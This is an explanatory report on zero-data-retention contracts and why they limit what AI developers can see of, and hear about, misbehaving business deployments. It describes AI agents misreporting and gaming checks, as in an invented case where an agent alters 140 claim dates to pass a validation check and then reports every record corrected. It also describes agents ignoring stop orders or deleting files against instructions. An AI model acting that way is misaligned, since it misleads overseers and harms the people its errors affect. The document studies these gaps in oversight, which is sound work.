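# Zero data retention and enterprise API terms: what AI developers cannot see when business deployments misbehave

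## What can a developer see when a business uses its model?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models, AI systems that take in and produce text, and sell other businesses access to them. The company that trained a model is its developer, and a business that builds the model into its own software, or gives it to its staff or customers, is a deployer. Many deployers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model a prompt and receive an output. Contracts settle what happens to that text afterwards, and some provide for zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines ZDR as the developer not storing prompts or outputs "at rest", that is, on disk, after returning the response.

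Businesses have good reasons to ask for zero data retention. Their prompts may contain health data, financial records or unpublished research, and they may have promised their own clients that no outside company would keep this information. The arrangement also limits what a developer can find out when its model deceives someone or does damage inside a deployer's systems.

### The path of a request

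Suppose an insurer has built an assistant that handles claims. A policyholder types a question on the insurer's website. The insurer's software combines the question with standing instructions for the model, the conversation so far, perhaps the text of the policy, and a list of tools the model may call, such as a claims lookup or a payment order. It sends all of this over the API to whichever company runs the model, and that company runs the model on the text and returns the output. If the output is an answer, the insurer's website displays it. If it is a tool call, the insurer's software carries out the action on the insurer's systems, adds the result to the conversation and sends a new request. In agentic use, the model takes a series of actions with tools, often with little human review, so this loop may run many times before anyone checks what the model has done.

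The model retains nothing from one request to the next. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, describes them as stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or outputs. The deployer's software therefore ordinarily resends the earlier conversation with each request. While a request is in progress, the company running the model has a good deal of text on its servers, but it cannot see the insurer's systems. An order to pay a claim passes through as a few lines of text, and any payment happens elsewhere.

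### Processing, scanning, storing, reading and training

Five different things can happen to the text at that company, and a contract may allow some of them while ruling out others.

The model has to process readable text to answer a request. Developers also often keep an intermediate numerical form of the prompt for a while so they don't have to compute it again for the next request. Anthropic treats this caching as compatible with zero data retention (ZDR) because the cache does not store the prompts and outputs themselves.

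A safety classifier, an automated system that labels text as possibly harmful, can scan prompts and outputs as they pass. Microsoft filters both in real time. If its monitoring algorithms find signs of abuse, an AI model may also review a sample of the customer's traffic, but Microsoft does not store the text for this automated review. Anthropic keeps classifier results for ZDR customers but, with some exceptions, does not keep the conversations that produced them. A developer may therefore know that a deployer's traffic triggered a classifier but be unable to see the text that triggered it.

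ZDR restricts retention, or storage. By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts and responses. OpenAI also stores whatever a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation that the deployer wants to resume later. It calls this data application state, and some features store it even for customers with ZDR.

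A developer may store a business's data without anyone ever reading it. Microsoft's human reviewers can open prompts and outputs only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they are part of a potentially abusive pattern of use, and a team manager must approve the access. OpenAI reserves the right to move certain customers, for certain models, from ZDR to an arrangement in which it keeps their content in encrypted logs that no human may review unless the law requires it. Developers can also study traffic that their researchers never open. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million actions that agents had requested over the API, and privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

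A developer that promises not to train on a customer's text, meaning not to use it to adjust a model, may still store it. Since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in, but it keeps those customers' prompts in the 30-day logs by default. GitHub quotes commitments from companies that host models for Copilot, its coding assistant. The quoted commitment from Google covers only training, while the one from Amazon also covers storing and logging.

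ZDR stops the developer from storing most customer data, which also prevents most human reading of it. The developer still processes and scans the data. OpenAI and others make a separate promise about training to business customers, whether or not they have ZDR.

### Whose customer, whose user

How a business gets access to the model determines which company does these five things and whether the developer deals directly with the people who watch the model work.

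| Kind of access | Developer's customer | End user | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, such as Claude Free or Pro | The person using it | The same person | The developer |
| Workplace product, such as ChatGPT Enterprise | The employer | Its staff | The developer |
| Direct API access | The deployer | The deployer's staff or customers; nobody, if the software runs unattended | The developer |
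| Cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud provider, the deployer, or both | The deployer's staff or customers | The cloud provider or the developer |
| Tool built on the API, such as Copilot or Cursor | The toolmaker | Often a programmer at a company that pays the toolmaker | The developer or a cloud provider |

Workplace products look like consumer apps, but the employer signs the contract. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers control how long it retains their data. Anthropic does not offer ZDR for its Team and Enterprise interfaces, except under a separate arrangement for Claude Code, its coding agent, on Enterprise plans. In these products, the developer at least designs the interface where employees see the model's answers.

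When a business uses a model through direct API access, its customers may not know which company's model is answering. A policyholder on an insurer's website, for example, sees the insurer's page. Data protection law reflects this distance between the developer and the user. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* names the commercial customer as the controller of personal data in prompts, meaning the party that decides what to do with it, and Anthropic as a processor acting on the customer's behalf. OpenAI makes its zero data retention customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

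When a business uses a model through a cloud provider, the developer may not see any of the traffic. Microsoft tells customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon stores some traffic for certain models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not share it with either company. If Amazon suspects a violation, it emails the address on the deployer's account.

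Whether Anthropic processes a deployer's data depends on the specific service, not just the cloud provider. Anthropic is the data processor for Claude in Microsoft's Foundry service, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says that the company also operates the model there. Amazon customers can choose between Bedrock, where Amazon processes the data, and Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic does. Google Cloud likewise offers one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Two deployers might therefore both say that they use Claude "on AWS" even though Anthropic handles prompts from only one of them.

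Tools built on the API put another company between the model developer and the customer. Cursor, a code editor with AI features, sends all requests through its own servers and assembles the final prompt there, even when the programmer supplies a personal API key, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor has ZDR agreements with its model providers for users who turn on its privacy mode. GitHub has ZDR agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, except for Claude Fable 5, one of the models for which Anthropic requires retention. GitHub also uses three hosts for its Claude models, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, so whether Anthropic handles a given Copilot request can depend on where GitHub sends it.

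Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so others can run it themselves. GitHub and Microsoft do, and they send no prompts to Moonshot. GitHub warns that this model may be less aligned than the others in Copilot and more likely to produce harmful content.

### Traffic without context

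A developer that runs the model and may analyze the traffic may still be unable to tell which requests belong together. In its study of agents, Anthropic could link requests in Claude Code, its own product, and follow an agent's work from start to finish. On its public API, it had "no reliable way" to group separate requests into sessions, so it examined 998,481 tool calls individually, each with the instructions and conversation that came with it.

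Anthropic could only guess at what happened outside the request. It could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place. In one of the riskiest groups of actions, agents planted hidden code, disguised as ordinary software features, to steal access keys. Anthropic believed that many such data thefts were tests. An agent that appeared to be working alone might have had a human checking its output later. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it also found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A transcript is the best evidence a developer can get of what its model did, but some judgments about harm require facts that only the deployer has.

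### Misuse and misbehavior

Misuse is a person using the model to do harm, while misbehavior is the model acting against the wishes or interests of those it works for. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, someone disguises a threat as routine research to get the model's help. In the second, an agent keeps acting after the user tells it to stop. Misbehavior need not involve anything like malice. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what users intend.

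Much of the automated scanning targets misuse. Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for recurring signs that a customer is breaking its code of conduct. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a newer system that looks for stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. A model's misbehavior is harder to recognize from the words alone. A command to delete a folder is ordinary in software work, but it is misbehavior if the user had said to leave the folder alone. A classifier can catch this when the instruction and the command are in the same request. On a long task they may not be, because the deployer's software may have shortened the history or split the work among several agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing safety systems under ZDR judge each interaction individually, and that some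 serious risks show only across several.

Incentives to report problems also differ. Someone who misuses a model is very unlikely to report it to the developer, but a deployer whose agent ignored an order to stop is the injured party and may well want the developer to know, if it noticed.

### Seeing the transcript or hearing from someone

A developer can learn that a deployment misbehaved from the transcript, which records prompts, outputs and tool calls, or from someone who reports it. ZDR removes most of the developer's access to transcripts. When a classifier flags a conversation, staff generally cannot read it to find out why, although Anthropic may keep a flagged session even for a ZDR customer. Retrospective review means searching stored transcripts for problems that nobody noticed at the time, so the developer can do this only with transcripts it kept. For example, a developer that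 discovers during testing that its model sometimes reports failed checks as passed could search the past few weeks of stored transcripts for the same behavior. If it has no stored transcripts, it can still build a new classifier to detect the behavior from then on.

The deployer may still have the transcript. A respondent on Microsoft's question-and-answer site told one deployer that ZDR affects only storage and review on the platform's side. The deployer's own application logs, chat histories and tracing tools can still hold the same text. The developer can see it only if the deployer finds it and agrees to share it.

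The remaining way for a developer to learn of a problem is for someone to report it. Consumer apps store chats and have feedback buttons, so a user who sees something wrong can immediately send the conversation to the developer. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot open consumer conversations, but they can when a user shares one as feedback or when enforcing the usage policy requires a review.

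A product built on the API has a feedback button only if the deployer adds one, and complaints made with it go to the deployer first. A policyholder who catches an insurer's claims assistant in a lie will complain to the insurer. Someone there then has to work out that the fault lay in the model and not in the insurer's own software, and pass the complaint on, possibly to a cloud provider with its own support desk and its own contract with the developer. A programmer using Copilot at work depends on a similar chain through an employer and GitHub. Each person in the chain has to decide that the report is worth the trouble. If it reaches the developer and the deployment was under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer usually has no copy of the conversation and must ask the deployer for one to check the report.

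## What do the contracts let developers keep?

Under their standard API terms, OpenAI and Anthropic generally store a business's prompts and outputs for up to a month. Some businesses negotiate to have less kept, but the developer may still keep some data. Whether a copy of a particular agent's data remains also depends on the agent's tools and cloud platform.

### Standard terms

OpenAI keeps two separate stores of data. The first is its abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days but may hold longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The second is in its Responses API, an interface for conversations and tool use, which saves responses for at least 30 days unless the deployer turns storage off.

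Anthropic's standard terms are harder to determine. As of June 8, 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If a classifier flags a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps customer feedback for five years.

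On December 4, 2026, however, Anthropic's technical documentation stated that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, called Covered Models, for which it has required 30-day retention since June. The same documentation labels one setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)" and refers readers to the commercial policy for the standard terms, so the statement may not mean that Anthropic discards ordinary API traffic at once. If Anthropic did, customers would have little reason to request ZDR.

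Other statements also point to storage. Anthropic's *Data usage*, dated May 26, 2026, gives 30 days as the standard retention period for commercial users of Claude Code, including those who reach it through the API. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the 30-day requirement changes nothing for organizations without ZDR, which would be untrue if Anthropic had previously been discarding their API traffic. The sentence about not retaining content comes from a list of commitments about what individual API features store, so it may not describe Anthropic's general logs. Anthropic most likely stores ordinary API content for up to 30 days, but a deployer for whom this matters should get the answer in its contract.

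Google's terms for its Gemini models depend on which contract the customer signed. Google Cloud runs safety classifiers over the traffic and may log prompts if they detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. It keeps those prompts for up to 90 days, and authorized employees may read them. The logging applies only to customers on Google's published online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers have to ask for an exemption.

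Google has logged more on the Gemini API, a simpler route to the same models. Under the April 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google logs paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited period. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an earlier Google announcement that set this period at 55 days, effective December 2024.

### Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR

OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR) options both keep prompts and outputs out of its abuse monitoring logs, with a rare exception for images and files. A customer needs OpenAI's approval for either option and must accept additional requirements.

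Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR) differ in how they treat application state. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the deployer can still use every feature, including those that save conversations. If an insurer's claims assistant sends an ordinary request through the Responses API and does not turn storage off, OpenAI saves the response for at least 30 days, even though it stays out of the abuse logs. Under ZDR, OpenAI ignores any request to save a response, so the insurer has to store the conversation itself.

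Either arrangement may cover only part of a company. An OpenAI customer can choose ZDR for one project, Modified Abuse Monitoring for another and ordinary logging for a third. Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organization account, and the customer can then turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace in that account. So even if a bank "has ZDR", the developer may still have a record of what one of the bank's agents did.

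A company that cares only about where its data is stored may end up outside OpenAI's ordinary logs. A business that wants OpenAI to store its data in a particular country outside the United States must first get approval for one of the abuse monitoring controls. In Japan, Canada or the United Kingdom, for example, this means Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR.

Anthropic now calls its original zero data retention arrangement Legacy ZDR, to distinguish it from a newer one. Legacy ZDR requires Anthropic's approval and does not cover prompts that a customer's employees try out in the Claude Console, the website where customers manage their API accounts.

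### What developers can keep under ZDR

Anthropic's main exception to zero data retention is broad. Besides classifier results, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of any flagged chat or session for up to two years. It may also keep whatever the law requires.

OpenAI's standing exception is narrower. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. To keep more, it must give a customer advance written notice that it is withdrawing ZDR for particular models. OpenAI can use one form of withdrawal, called Safety Retention, when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its usage policies or the customer's agreement.

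These exceptions mostly preserve evidence of misuse. If someone tries to build malware with the model, a classifier may flag the exchange, and the developer can then keep the transcript. But if a claims assistant falsely tells a policyholder that a document never arrived, a classifier that detects forbidden requests is unlikely to flag the exchange, and under ZDR the developer keeps no copy. For the same reason, developers probably have no transcripts of much of the misbehavior they would want to study.

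The term "zero data retention" (ZDR) has also become less precise. Google Cloud may log prompts and responses from its security model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Google considers this consistent with ZDR for Master Agreement customers because its staff have no right to read the logs. Under Anthropic's newer arrangement, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Bonifacic (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers can now keep the prompts and responses on their own servers.

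### When a cloud provider holds the data

A deployer that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock chooses its retention setting with Amazon. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon does not retain prompts or outputs for Claude Opus 4.8, whichever setting the customer chooses. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which are Covered Models, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, so the customer must agree to let Amazon keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and let Amazon's staff read them. If the customer's setting forbids this, Bedrock rejects the request. Amazon, in coordination with Anthropic, can exempt some customers.

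Amazon does not share this text with Anthropic. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to opt in to such sharing, but by November 23 AWS had made that setting obsolete and assigned the reviewing to its own staff. So if a reviewer finds that Claude has deceived a customer, Anthropic will depend on Amazon to pass the finding on.

For the version of Claude that Google manages, whether prompts and responses are logged depends on the model. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for models from other companies, but it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days for those it designates "Advanced AI". The designation covers all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna lines. It covers Claude Opus and Sonnet only when a customer uses certain newer versions in Anthropic's program for verified cybersecurity work. Google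 and the model's developer both run automated tools over the logs, and Google Cloud employees may read what the tools flag. A customer can avoid the logging only if the model's developer offers zero data retention for that model and approves the project.

It is unclear whether Anthropic receives these logs. As of November 23, 2026, Google stated that customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google Cloud can also send logs to certain developers. But Anthropic tells customers that the retained data "stays in GCP", Google's cloud. Google's statement mentions only those June models, not their successors, so it may be left over from their launch, when Amazon had a similar rule. Or both statements could be true, if Anthropic's tools examine the logs without copying them.

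The table sets out the main terms in force in late 2026.

| Service and arrangement | Content stored | Who holds it | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, plus application state | OpenAI | Longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it |
| OpenAI API, Modified Abuse Monitoring | Application state only | OpenAI | Needs approval; rare exception for images and files |
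| OpenAI API, ZDR | None on eligible features, apart from short-lived working data | Nobody at OpenAI | Needs approval; suspected child abuse images; OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for a named customer and model |
| Anthropic API, standard | Up to 30 days, on the likeliest reading | Anthropic | Flagged content for up to 2 years |
| Anthropic API, Legacy ZDR | None on eligible features | Nobody at Anthropic | Needs approval; classifier results; flagged content for up to 2 years; normally excludes Covered Models |
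| Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock | None | Nobody | The customer's setting makes no difference |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | Up to 30 days | Amazon | Amazon may read it but does not share it with Anthropic |
| "Advanced AI" models on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | Google | Developer may approve an exemption; statements conflict on sharing Claude data |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts from suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Google | Master Agreement customers are exempt by default |

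### Which agents leave a copy

ZDR does not cover every tool that an agent can call. On Anthropic's API, coverage depends mainly on whether the tool needs Anthropic to store data.

Anthropic's bash tool, for example, lets Claude run commands on the deployer's machine. Anthropic does not need to keep anything between requests, so the tool is eligible for ZDR. The same is true of the tools for editing files and operating a web browser. The computer use tool lets Claude control a desktop using screenshots that the deployer captures and stores. The memory tool lets Claude write notes for later, also in the deployer's storage.

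Several other features do need storage at Anthropic, so Anthropic excludes them from ZDR:

- Code execution runs programs in a container, an isolated workspace on Anthropic's side, and Anthropic may retain the container's data for up to 30 days.
- Batch processing takes a large set of requests to answer later, and Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days.
- Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent's sessions, and it keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. A self-hosted version, where the customer stores the transcripts, is eligible for Legacy ZDR.

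Suppose two insurers both have ZDR and both use Claude to process claims. The first runs its agent on its own servers, with a command line and access to the claims database. The second uses Claude Managed Agents. If both agents wrongly close a hundred claims, Anthropic will have a full transcript of the second agent's work, unless the insurer has deleted it, and probably no transcript of the first's. This difference doesn't depend on how risky the work is. Commands run on a company's own machines are eligible for ZDR even though they can do serious damage.

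Anthropic keeps the second insurer's transcript to run the service. Its staff may never read it, but it remains available if the insurer complains and agrees to an investigation.

A deployer can also lose ZDR coverage for some data by accident. In most cases, Anthropic's API does not block a Legacy ZDR customer from using an ineligible feature, and ordinary retention rules then apply to the data the feature handles. For example, the basic web search tool is eligible, but versions from February 2026 onward filter results by running code, which makes them ineligible unless the deployer turns the filtering off. A programmer who updates the tool could therefore change what Anthropic stores without realizing it.

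OpenAI's ZDR exclusions differ slightly from Anthropic's. Both companies exclude their hosted agents and batch services, but OpenAI lets ZDR customers run code in containers it hosts, through the Responses API. It deletes a container's data when the container expires or is deleted. For a long task that runs in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for roughly ten minutes so the deployer's software can collect it. An agent can therefore run programs on OpenAI's infrastructure without leaving a lasting record there.

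Zero data retention on Google Cloud depends on several settings. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells customers to turn off storage in the Interactions API, which saves prompts and responses by default. Google also writes some cached data to disk for up to 24 hours unless the customer disables this. Its Deep Research agent keeps prompts and search results for seven days. Customers cannot turn this off, but they can delete a session sooner.

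### Coding assistants and other intermediaries

Agents often get access to company systems through coding assistants, and the assistants' retention terms often come from a contract that the programmer's employer did not sign. Cursor and GitHub have their own ZDR agreements with model developers. A company could therefore have standard retention in its direct contract with Anthropic while its programmers' requests to Claude go through GitHub under ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a similar arrangement for the Fable models, in which certain products built on Claude may offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic calls this a temporary measure while it introduces its newer system.

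ZDR can cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in two ways. Legacy ZDR applies if programmers use Claude Code with an API key from an organization that has the arrangement. Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan need a separate ZDR offering, which Anthropic must enable for them. It covers only sessions logged in to the company's account, not an employee's personal one, so Anthropic lets administrators restrict logins to the company's organization.

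Even under ZDR, Anthropic's Claude Code by default saves each session in plain text on the user's machine for 30 days so that the user can resume it. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the best record of why it did so may therefore be on one employee's laptop.

### Why customers want ZDR

Confidentiality is the most obvious reason customers want zero data retention (ZDR). If a developer's staff can read the client documents a lawyer puts into a prompt, the lawyer may worry that an opponent will argue the client has lost legal privilege, the protection that keeps such communications out of court. Banks and hospitals have their own confidentiality duties. In *为什么国内AI公司签不了“零数据留存协议”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the lawyer You Yunting describes ZDR as almost standard for legal, financial and medical customers abroad. You Yunting argues that Chinese providers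 cannot offer it because Chinese law requires them to keep network logs for at least six months, review user input and report illegal content.

For many US hospitals, ZDR is a choice about risk, not a legal necessity. HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health information, does not by itself require a developer to delete prompts immediately. Anthropic offers a HIPAA-ready service that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells customers who use it that they do not also need ZDR. But Anthropic's agreement on health data covers Claude Code used with an API key only if the organization has ZDR.

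Every stored copy is a real risk, because an intruder could steal it, a dishonest employee could read it or a court could demand it. OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions to their deletion periods where the law requires it. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with ZDR, because it had no logs of their traffic to preserve. Willison had raised a related worry in 2024, that someone might subpoena Google's Gemini API logs. A deployer that has promised to delete its clients' data after a week cannot keep that promise if a court orders its supplier to preserve the data.

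Companies also fear for their trade secrets. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that some executives expect developers to learn from their data and eventually compete with them. An anonymous adviser, whose company works closely with Anthropic, described an "almost allergic reaction" to the 30-day rule among many companies. Developers promise not to train on business data with or without ZDR, but ZDR makes that promise easier to believe because a developer cannot later reuse text it never stored.

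Anthropic reports that its enterprise customers generally understood why retention helps safety, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to accept. According to Forlini, companies are increasingly interested in running open models on equipment or cloud systems they control, even though this takes more expertise and may mean giving up the most capable models. A developer that insists on retention may therefore lose some customers, and if they run another company's open model themselves, no developer will receive even a classifier result from their traffic.

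## How does a report get from a business to the developer?

A report of misbehavior can stall anywhere between the person who notices the damage and the developer's staff who study model behavior.

In an invented case, a home insurer with ZDR runs an agent on its own servers every night and reaches the model through the API. One night the agent has to correct 2,000 claim records that fail a validation check. In 140 of them it cannot find the error, so it changes the date of the damage to one that passes the check. It then reports that it has corrected all 2,000 records.

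### Noticing the damage

Nobody at the insurer reads the agent's work line by line. A manager sees the short report the next morning, and the validation check, the only automatic test of the agent's work, now finds no errors. Someone would have investigated a crash, but the records look right and match the agent's report. The first person with a reason to object is a policyholder whose claim the insurer rejects seven weeks later because the altered date falls before the policy began. The policyholder complains about a wrong date without knowing that the insurer uses an agent.

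Many businesses buy software to monitor how their staff use AI, but it mostly looks for problems other than misbehavior by the AI itself. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of security products that draw on its Compliance API, which gives customers records of their own organization's activity. Most of these products look for leaked data, risky behavior by employees or excessive access rights. Software that searches text for card numbers and passwords will not detect an error such as a wrong date. A few products come closer to detecting AI misbehavior, such as Capsule Security's, which offers "rogue-agent detection".

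Problems are easier to notice in a coding assistant, because a programmer is often watching. In Claude Code, Claude can also draft a feedback report when a tool keeps failing, when the user points out a mistake or when Claude notices one itself. The draft stays on the user's machine until the user sends it. Anthropic offers this feature only in interactive terminal sessions that run on the user's own machine and use the Claude API, so an agent that runs unattended, like the insurer's, cannot use it. The drafts also offer weak protection against deception, because an agent that has just reported a false success is unlikely to draft a report about it.

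### Tracing it to the model

The complaint reaches a claims handler, who can think of more likely explanations than a deceptive model. The policyholder may have entered the wrong date, or a colleague may have mistyped it. The insurer's software may have garbled a correct instruction from the model. The claims database may show only that an automated account made the change. To establish that the model was at fault, someone needs the transcript, which under ZDR normally means the insurer's copy.

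If the insurer's model is Claude, the Compliance API will not supply one. For Claude Enterprise, the workplace product, Anthropic provides the content of chats and, in beta, of Claude Code sessions, including prompts, responses and tool calls. For the API platform, it provides only a feed of events, such as someone creating an API key or downloading a file, with no prompts or responses.

ZDR also leaves the business with fewer records. By default, Anthropic keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines for six years. The employer can retrieve them through the Compliance API, and might therefore be able to look up what a coding agent did two years ago. The API does not capture sessions under ZDR, so the employer has only the temporary copy on the programmer's laptop.

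A deployer that wants its own record has to set one up before anything goes wrong. The simplest way is to have its software save every prompt, output and tool result. It can also use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does step by step. Anthropic has a beta feature that exports such records to a service of the deployer's choice, which holds them outside Anthropic under that service's retention terms. The export works under ZDR as long as the feature that produced the records is eligible for ZDR. For customers with the HIPAA arrangement, Anthropic mentions exporting only metadata, meaning facts about a request and not its text.

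Anthropic recommends that companies that need a log of every Claude Code request use a gateway, a server that relays traffic between their programmers and the model. Anthropic's own gateway records which employee made each request and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud*, also relays a usage metric for each request to a collector on the company's network. A usage metric can show that a request took place without recording its text, so a company needs to check what its logs contain. Sessions that go through a gateway do not qualify for Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, which is a further difficulty for companies that handle health data.

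Full logs also bring back some of the risk that ZDR removes, so the invented insurer deletes its agent's transcripts after 30 days. When the complaint arrives in the seventh week, the transcript of that night no longer exists. An engineer compares the claims database with an old backup, finds the 140 altered dates, and confirms from the usage records that the agent was running at the time. The engineer is fairly sure that the model chose the dates but cannot show what it had read or whether the insurer's own instructions had encouraged that choice.

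### Deciding to pass it on

The insurer now urgently has to restore the records, reopen the claims it wrongly rejected and stop the agent from doing this again. It can do all of this without the developer. To prevent a repeat, for example, it can remove the agent's permission to change dates or switch to another model. Writing a report takes staff time, and most of the benefit goes to other businesses whose agents might do the same thing.

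The insurer's managers also have reasons to keep quiet. A report would reveal that they let an agent edit claims without review, and it would create a written record that a policyholder's lawyer might obtain. Unless the law requires them to report the problem, they may prefer just to fix it. If the insurer bought the agent from a software company, that company has even more to lose, because it sells the same agent to other insurers. It may treat the episode as a bug in its own product and never tell the company that trained the model.

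Even a manager who wants to report may not feel free to send the evidence. A customer can still volunteer a transcript under ZDR, but the insurer's privacy promises to its policyholders might prevent it. The insurer could remove names and addresses first, but it would have to leave the dates in, since they are the evidence.

Some channels have terms that a business with confidential data can hardly accept. OpenAI's *Chat model feedback* is a public form for examples of models falling short, and anyone who fills it in agrees that OpenAI may use the data for training and evaluations. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company may train on conversations business customers send as feedback. Under its agreement with health customers, Anthropic does not expect to find protected health information in certain places, including support tickets, so a hospital should not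 paste a patient's transcript into one.

### Buttons and commands

Reports are easiest to send from products whose interface the developer designed. When an employee clicks the thumbs-down button in one of Anthropic's workplace products, Anthropic stores the whole conversation. It leaves out raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside sources such as Google Drive, unless someone copied that content into the chat. It also separates the feedback from the user's and customer's identities before using it. These measures protect the customer but make misbehavior harder to investigate. If Claude misdescribed a document it read through a connector, Anthropic's staff would see the description without the document and might have no way to ask the customer for it.

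An employer can remove the feedback buttons altogether. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a switch for account owners, and Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* describes a similar one for API customers. The Console switch controls feedback from members of the customer's own organization, not from the people who use its products. Raycast, which makes a desktop app with AI features, offers its business customers the same choice, and its *AI Feedback Control* gives privacy as the typical reason for hiding the buttons.

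ChatGPT users can report a conversation from a menu, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* mentions no setting for turning feedback on or off, though an employer may be able to restrict feedback elsewhere.

Coding agents have typed commands instead. In Claude Code, a programmer can enter /feedback or /bug, choose how much of the session to include and confirm before anything leaves the machine. According to Anthropic, the report goes to the company only if the programmer is signed in to Anthropic directly. If the programmer uses Claude through another provider, Claude Code saves the report as an archive on the programmer's machine, and the programmer has to forward it. Few people are likely to take that extra step. Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* states that error reporting and telemetry to the company are off by default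 on the cloud platforms, so Anthropic will not get an automatic signal either.

The amount of evidence in a Claude-drafted report depends on how the user sends it. Claude Code announces a draft on a small card, and the user can press a key twice to send it without the transcript. If the user opens the draft for review first, Claude Code includes the transcript by default, as long as it is still available. Either way, Anthropic receives the description, the model and software version, and the IDs of recent API requests. Users can easily miss a draft because Claude Code shows at most three cards per session by default. It deletes a draft after 30 days, or sooner if ten newer ones fill the queue.

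ZDR blocks this route. Anthropic leaves the drafting tool out of Claude Code for organizations with ZDR. If the tool appears anyway, sending fails with a message that feedback collection is unavailable to organizations with custom data retention policies. ZDR almost certainly blocks the reports that users write with /feedback too, because Claude Code submits them the same way as drafts, and Anthropic disables features that need to store prompts for these customers. This removes the convenient way to volunteer a transcript from deployments where Anthropic does not already have one. A programmer at such a company can still export the conversation as plain text and email it, if the employer allows that.

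OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a /feedback command. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists it as on by default and includes a setting to turn it off. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes settings that a company can enforce from defaults that employees can change. It does not name feedback among the enforceable settings, so if a company turns the command off, an employee may be able to turn it back on.

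### Safety addresses, bounties and support tickets

The insurer built its agent directly on the API, so the engineer has to find a channel outside the product.

In July 2026, Anthropic listed four channels for outsiders to report problems. Users can email usersafety@anthropic.com about safety issues and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Security vulnerabilities can be reported through a form, and bug bounties pay people for finding flaws in Anthropic's security or its classifiers. Researchers can also contact the company informally. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* asks researchers to report safety and security issues with the API through its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program.

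Vulnerability forms and bounties suit flaws that someone can demonstrate. A prompt that gets past a classifier will probably work again, and the developer can try it. But the engineer's model did something wrong once, inside a claims system that the developer cannot access. Anthropic's safety address is a better fit because it is not limited to security, although an engineer with a data problem may never think of it as a safety issue.

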